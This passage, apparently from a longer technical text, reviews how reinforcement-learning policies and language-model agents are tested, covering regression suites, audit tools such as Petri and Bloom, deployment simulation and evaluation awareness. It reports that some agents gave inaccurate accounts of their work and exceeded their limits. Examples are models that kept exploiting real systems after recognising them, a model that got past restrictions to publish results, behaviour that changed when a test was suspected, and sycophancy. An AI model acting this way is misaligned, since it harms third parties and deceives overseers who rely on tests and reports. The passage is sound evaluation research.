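*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* measures how large the first bias can be. MDPFuzz found tests that one strong policy failed in a simplified *Breakout*, and 20 similarly strong policies failed only 23.5% of those tests on average. Replacing the first policy with an equally good one would therefore raise the pass rate from 0% to about 76%, which a developer might mistake for a great improvement.

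The paper's own method, mentioned earlier, lets a group of policies vote on each candidate test:

1. All policies in the group run from the same starting state, with the same random events.
2. If every policy fails, the program discards the test, because it may be impossible.
3. Otherwise, the difficulty of the test is the share of policies that fail. If 12 of 15 fail, it is 0.8.
4. The program places the test in a two-dimensional grid like that of MAP-Elites, according to how much the states the policies reach differ from each other and how confident the policies are at the start.
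5. Each cell keeps only its most difficult test.

The researchers trained more than 100 policies for each of four small Atari-style games. They ranked the policies by reward and assigned them alternately to two groups, with 15 used to select tests and 20 used to evaluate those tests. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps. The table shows results for candidate tests from MDPFuzz.

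| Game | Failure rate of the 20 policies, tests from one policy | Increase with 15 voters, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 42.1% | about 5 |
| *Breakout* | 23.5% | about 17 |
| *Seaquest* | 49.8% | about 10 |
| *Space Invaders* | 87.7% | about 6 |

In *Space Invaders*, only 38% of the tests from one policy were solvable by any policy in the group, so much of the high failure rate probably came from impossible tests. The vote removes these impossible tests, but the remaining ones were still harder on average.

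The grid also made the suites more varied in three of the games. In *Space Invaders*, the policies encountered about 31 different observations per test, compared with 2.3 when the researchers kept only the 2,500 most difficult tests. In *Breakout*, the most difficult tests were slightly more varied than the grid's selection. Without the grid, the vote can also favour one policy's strengths. In *Asterix*, a single policy accounted for 91% of passes on the 2,500 most difficult tests.

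Adding more policies to the vote has diminishing returns. The highest possible difficulty is 0.8 with five policies, 0.93 with 15 and 0.95 with 20, while the computation grows in proportion to the number of policies.

These results support using such a suite on other policies from the same kind of training. All the policies came from one algorithm and one training script, and the researchers didn't retrain a policy and test its successor. The second step also removes solvable tests that no current policy can pass, although a later version might. Developers can keep those in a separate list and rerun them after each major improvement.

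### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A regression suite can also miss a change because no test measures it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was markedly *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

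OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review. The results of automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk and was researching related problems, but its release process did not test for it.

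OpenAI therefore had to weigh good measurements against the testers' vague unease, and it released the update. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and OpenAI believes the combination may have caused the problem. Testing changes one at a time can't reveal such effects. Ten optional changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, which may be too many to test, but the practical minimum is to test the exact combination that will be released.

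Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is indirect or qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. This is all the company's own account, and the post contains no measurements of how sycophantic the model was before or after.

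### When the suite becomes training material

Among other changes, that update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also says it uses such ratings as one measure in its user trials. If training makes answers more agreeable and users reward agreeable answers, the change that made the behaviour worse will also make the trial results look good. A test gives much weaker evidence about a policy that was trained on what the test measures.

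A fixed regression suite can understate a policy's failure rate if developers train the policy on the tests it failed. Suppose a policy fails 50 of 1,000 tests, and developers train it on those 50 starting states until it passes every test in the suite. If the policy has learned only what to do in those exact states, it will still fail in about 5% of similar new situations.

Developers can overfit to a test suite without training on it. Suppose they produce 20 versions of a policy that all have a true failure rate of 5%, test each on 1,000 situations and keep the one with the best score. If the results are independent, the chosen version will show a failure rate of about 3.7% on average, just by luck. The versions will usually share many failures, which makes the effect smaller, but it recurs whenever developers use the same suite to choose a version.

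It therefore helps to write several variants of each failure, train on some and keep the others for testing. Developers can also keep a second suite only for release decisions, and replace its tests once the results have influenced further training. The old tests are still worth running, because a policy that fails a situation it has practised has clearly regressed.

A small hidden suite can reveal severe overfitting. In the example with 50 repaired failures, 100 new situations would have a more than 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. But measuring a small difference between the two suites takes thousands of tests, as does measuring one between two versions of a policy.

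## Testing language-model agents

A language-model agent is a policy whose observations and actions are mostly text. A program called the *scaffold* gives the model a request, carries out the commands it writes (for example, to open a file or send an email), and adds the results to the conversation. The model then writes its next command, and this continues until the task is finished or time runs out.

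The state of a language-model agent includes much more than the conversation. If someone asks an agent to delete duplicate files from a shared folder, what happens next depends on the files, the tools, the agent's permissions, and the standing instructions that the developer placed before the user's first message. The state also includes facts the agent can't see, such as whether a backup exists, so a deletion can be harmless in one run and permanent in another with an identical conversation.

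### Which earlier methods no longer work

Many of the earlier methods need something that testers of language-model agents don't have. For example, Pranger and colleagues proved safety from a table of next-state probabilities, but nobody has such a table for a company's email system or for what a user will say next. Developers can still measure neuron coverage, but in transformers it barely distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones.

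Pairwise coverage needs a list of variables, which text doesn't have. If a model uses 100,000 different word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 fragments. Prior Random Testing would need an order from easy to hard, and these messages have no natural one.

The most practical problem is resetting the environment. In cart-pole, a tester starts a new episode by setting four numbers, but a language-model agent may have edited a code repository, sent messages and changed a database, and the tester has to restore all of it. Williams and colleagues note that a typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change things outside the conversation. Rebuilding all this exactly may be impossible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead can cause the harm the test was meant to predict.

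The runs are also slow. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. If each run takes an hour, that is 3,000 hours of testing. Testers can do many runs in parallel, but each run needs its own copy of the environment.

Developers now mostly use two substitutes. They let another language model invent the situations, or they take situations from records of real use.

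### Audits by another model

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open-source tool in which one language model, the *auditor*, tests another, the *target*. An audit has five steps:

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, which describes a scenario in ordinary language. In one of them, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes that their doctor is poisoning them.
2. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents the result of every tool call.
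3. If a line of conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier message and try something else.
4. A third model, the *judge*, picks out relevant quotations from the transcript, then scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user.
5. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and improves the seed instructions.

The auditor invents all the tool results, which largely solves the reset problem. There are no real files or databases to restore, and going back to an earlier message restores nearly the whole state.

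Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model. The average scores are not failure rates, and Anthropic warns that they are rarely useful in absolute terms. For example, if ten of the 111 seeds can bring out deception and a model deceives the user in five of them, the overall rate is 4.5%. Adding 70 seeds about other subjects would lower it to 2.8%, even though the model hasn't changed.

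The judges were only moderately consistent. When the same model scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between its scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. As a judge, GPT-5 also rated itself, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, which fits the earlier concern that a judge may overlook the faults of similar models. Auditors made mistakes too, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as an auditor, confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts.

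People still have to think of the scenarios, because the models were poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch. The models were better at turning one seed scenario into several variants, so each idea now leads to many more tests. But an audit, like a hand-written suite, is limited by the scenarios people think of.

### Measuring a known behaviour

Petri is meant for discovering behaviours, whereas *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour, and language models then test for it in four stages. They first work out what the behaviour involves, then write scenarios that might bring it out. In the third stage, a model plays the user and the tools while the target responds. In the fourth, a judge scores each run from 1 to 10. The *elicitation rate* is the share of runs that score at least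 7.

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand to compare the judge models with people. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.93. The researchers also chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores. The correlation would probably be lower in an ordinary audit, where most scores may be low and the judge has to make finer distinctions.

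A rank correlation measures only whether two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order. If a judge scored every transcript two points too high, the correlation could still be perfect, but every transcript that should have scored 5 would score 7 and be counted as showing the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that the judge and the people agreed most on the low and high ones.

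They also tested Bloom on models with known faults. They instructed copies of Claude models to show ten unusual traits, such as flattery, and hid these instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original for every trait except self-promotion, which the original model showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a planted trait, but a trait that a model shows on instruction may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

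The results depend on which model plays the user. One planted trait was a tone that became increasingly cheerful during a conversation. With most models as the user, the altered target scored about 6 points higher on average than the original. With GPT-5 as the user, the gap was 1 point. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean that the target rarely shows the behaviour, or that the auditor was bad at eliciting it.

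The number of runs can also be misleading. Bloom can produce 50 tests from 50 scenarios, or from ten scenarios with five versions each. Gupta and colleagues found that some scenarios brought out the behaviour almost every time and others almost never. As with repeated runs in the cooking tests, a researcher may therefore learn little more from 50 tests based on ten such scenarios than from ten tests.

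Bloom is also less suitable for regression tests because it normally writes new scenarios each time, so a difference between two versions of an agent may come partly from the scenarios. Researchers can keep the exact wording the same, but only for tests with a single message and answer. Neither testing tool in its original form can show what happens when an agent changes real files or deals with real people, because a model invents the tool results.

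### Tests from records of real use

OpenAI's deployment simulation, introduced earlier, estimates a new model's failure rates by having it answer user messages from real conversations with an older model. Williams and colleagues pick these messages at random from recent use, and a grading model checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's answers to real users, so the developers can see how accurate the forecast was.

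Random selection gives common situations their proper weight, but only within the records OpenAI used. The main study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all use through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, even though models often act as agents in these situations.

Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. On the behaviours where both methods applied, the simulation was right in 92% of cases and the usual test in 54%.

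For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, but after the model's release.

| Behaviours | Simulation closer to the real rate |
|---|---|
| rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 |
| rate changed less | 3 of 9 |
| all | 11 of 20 |

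On the main measure of accuracy, the simulation was no better overall than a forecast of no change. It did better on the behaviours that changed, which OpenAI's public summary stresses. But nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change, and the forecast of no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 on all of them. The simulation is still useful because a forecast of no change cannot predict a new problem. In a retrospective test, the simulation would have revealed the false searches with a browser tool before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to make them.

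To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulated environment. Without that difference, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

### Simulating the tools

An agent's next action often depends on what a tool returns, so Williams and colleagues also had a language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with the company's programming agent. The imitating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that moment, and a database of earlier tool results, along with read-only access to network services.

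A judge model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair containing one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the imitating model had none of this help, and in 49.5% when it had all of it. A perfect imitation would give 50%. But GPT-5.4 did both the imitating and the judging, and it may miss the kinds of mistake it makes itself. The original run also helps less when the new model takes a different path, which is where new failures are most likely to appear.

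### How much of the space these tests cover

Neither approach can give a coverage percentage, because nobody has a list of all possible situations to divide by. But testers can use a random sample to estimate how likely the next conversation is to be of a kind they haven't seen. If they sort 100,000 sampled conversations into kinds and 400 of the kinds occur exactly once, that chance is about 400/100,000, or 0.4%. This *Good–Turing estimate* depends on how finely the testers divide the conversations, and it assumes that future use resembles the sample.

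The estimate doesn't work for audits because their scenarios are not a random sample. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions about politics, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones and some other models wrote more one-sided ones. Models therefore cover somewhat different questions, so it makes sense to use several.

Outside testers usually have no access to recent records. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own records. That is accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but WildChat contains ordinary chats, so testers can learn little from it about agents that use tools.

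### When the agent can tell that it is a test

A language model may detect signs of a test, such as an invented company name or an exam-style question, and act differently, which is known as *evaluation awareness*. A car's neural network normally doesn't do this. When a language model does, the state includes whether the situation looks like a test, and testers may be examining states that rarely occur in real use.

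Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and in 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 99% of tests, and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests. The two failure rates are

in tests: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%

in use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 5% ≈ 4.8%.

The agent fails about 32 times as often in use as in the tests. Running more tests would only measure the 0.15% more precisely. If testers knew which situations the agent took to be real, they could give those more weight, as in importance sampling. But they can't rely on what the agent says, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes this limitation in its own comparison of how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and during real use.

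A model's awareness that it is being evaluated can increase during training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presents joint work with the research organisation Apollo Research on models that pretend to be aligned while pursuing other aims. In an experimental OpenAI training run from this collaboration, evaluation awareness reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

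Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a run was a test, looked for reasoning that explicitly mentioned an alignment test, and looked for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how others will check or grade the model.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| separate copy calls the run a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
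| reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which is a strong reason to start from real conversations. But the first row overstates the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise. Many of these tests were also easy to recognise, for example because they asked for a file called "solution.py".

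The wording of the question can also affect the answer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore selects questions suited to each model and asks those questions about 413 test runs and 333 real ones.

### Making tests look real

Some signs of a test would also appear in real use, so they don't make the result misleading. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes signs that come from the task from signs that come from the environment. An agent that becomes suspicious when asked to handle secret documents would probably also become suspicious if a real user asked, but a tool that returns impossible results would make it suspicious only in the test. To separate the two kinds of sign, the institute compared its tests with records of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming agent.

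Petri's auditors gave many signs of the second kind. Some messages had dates from 2024, although the target's training data was more recent. The auditors also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a collection of real chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two ways to make models less likely to notice that they are being tested. The researchers rewrote the seed instructions with more concrete detail and added a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back implausible ones. On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced mentions of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the checking model alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to fall too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

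To look natural, the new scenarios presented opportunities for misbehaviour later and less obviously, and some targets unexpectedly never noticed them. Several models showed less unprompted initiative in these scenarios, but this may be because they never faced the decision the tests were meant to examine. A tester can check for this by recording whether the target opened the file or message that contains the opportunity.

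Petri 3.0 can also run the target with the standing instructions and scaffold from its real product. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool is independent of any AI developer.

### A condition that nobody meant to test

An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The prompt said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding with an outside company that supplied the environment. In six runs, the models reached the real systems of three organisations and gained unauthorised access.

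Both the agent's observations and the designers' notes were wrong about the state, so a coverage table for these exercises would have listed every run under "no internet access". Anthropic found the six runs only by searching 141,006 transcripts after a similar incident at OpenAI. The resulting rate of one run in 23,500 depends partly on how often the connection was open and the exercise led a model to look outside, so it is not the models' failure rate. Four of the six runs came from the same scenario.

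The earlier example of evaluation awareness assumed that an agent behaves better when it suspects a test. Here, believing that everything was simulated made the models more willing to cause damage, so awareness can distort results in either direction.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment. This is reasonable for the early steps, when the models had been told that everything was simulated. But in all four runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the model later recognised that the system was real and continued. Continuing looks like a fault by the earlier definition, since the model could have stopped. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not. The newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading these differences as a trend,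 because the three models faced different scenarios.

### What short tests missed at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a new model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company's existing tests had not captured these failures, which appeared only when employees used the model. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it published results on a public website despite instructions to share them only within the company. The model took about an hour to get past the restrictions, so a test that ended after 30 minutes would have recorded no failure.

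Longer runs are riskier even if the risk per step is constant. If each step has a 0.01% chance of starting something unauthorised, the chance that this happens at least once is about 0.5% in a run of 50 steps and about 39% in a run of 5,000. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long runs, which would make later steps riskier. Some failures consisted of steps that each looked acceptable, so a judge examining them one at a time would have passed them all.

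OpenAI stopped internal use of the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It then repeated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI gives no numbers, and a suite of past failures makes any change look like an improvement, as with the regression suites described earlier. The repeated runs also didn't always reproduce the misbehaviour, partly because OpenAI could not rebuild the environments exactly. Its report that it saw no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use is more informative, although this use was limited and closely monitored.

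### A release that tests stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than the previous one in the company's tests. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

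This time OpenAI had regression tests for the behaviour in question and acted on the results. Its release process for the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw included no test for sycophancy. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, but doesn't name them. None of these articles gives failure rates or numbers of runs, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or whether the model recognised the tests.
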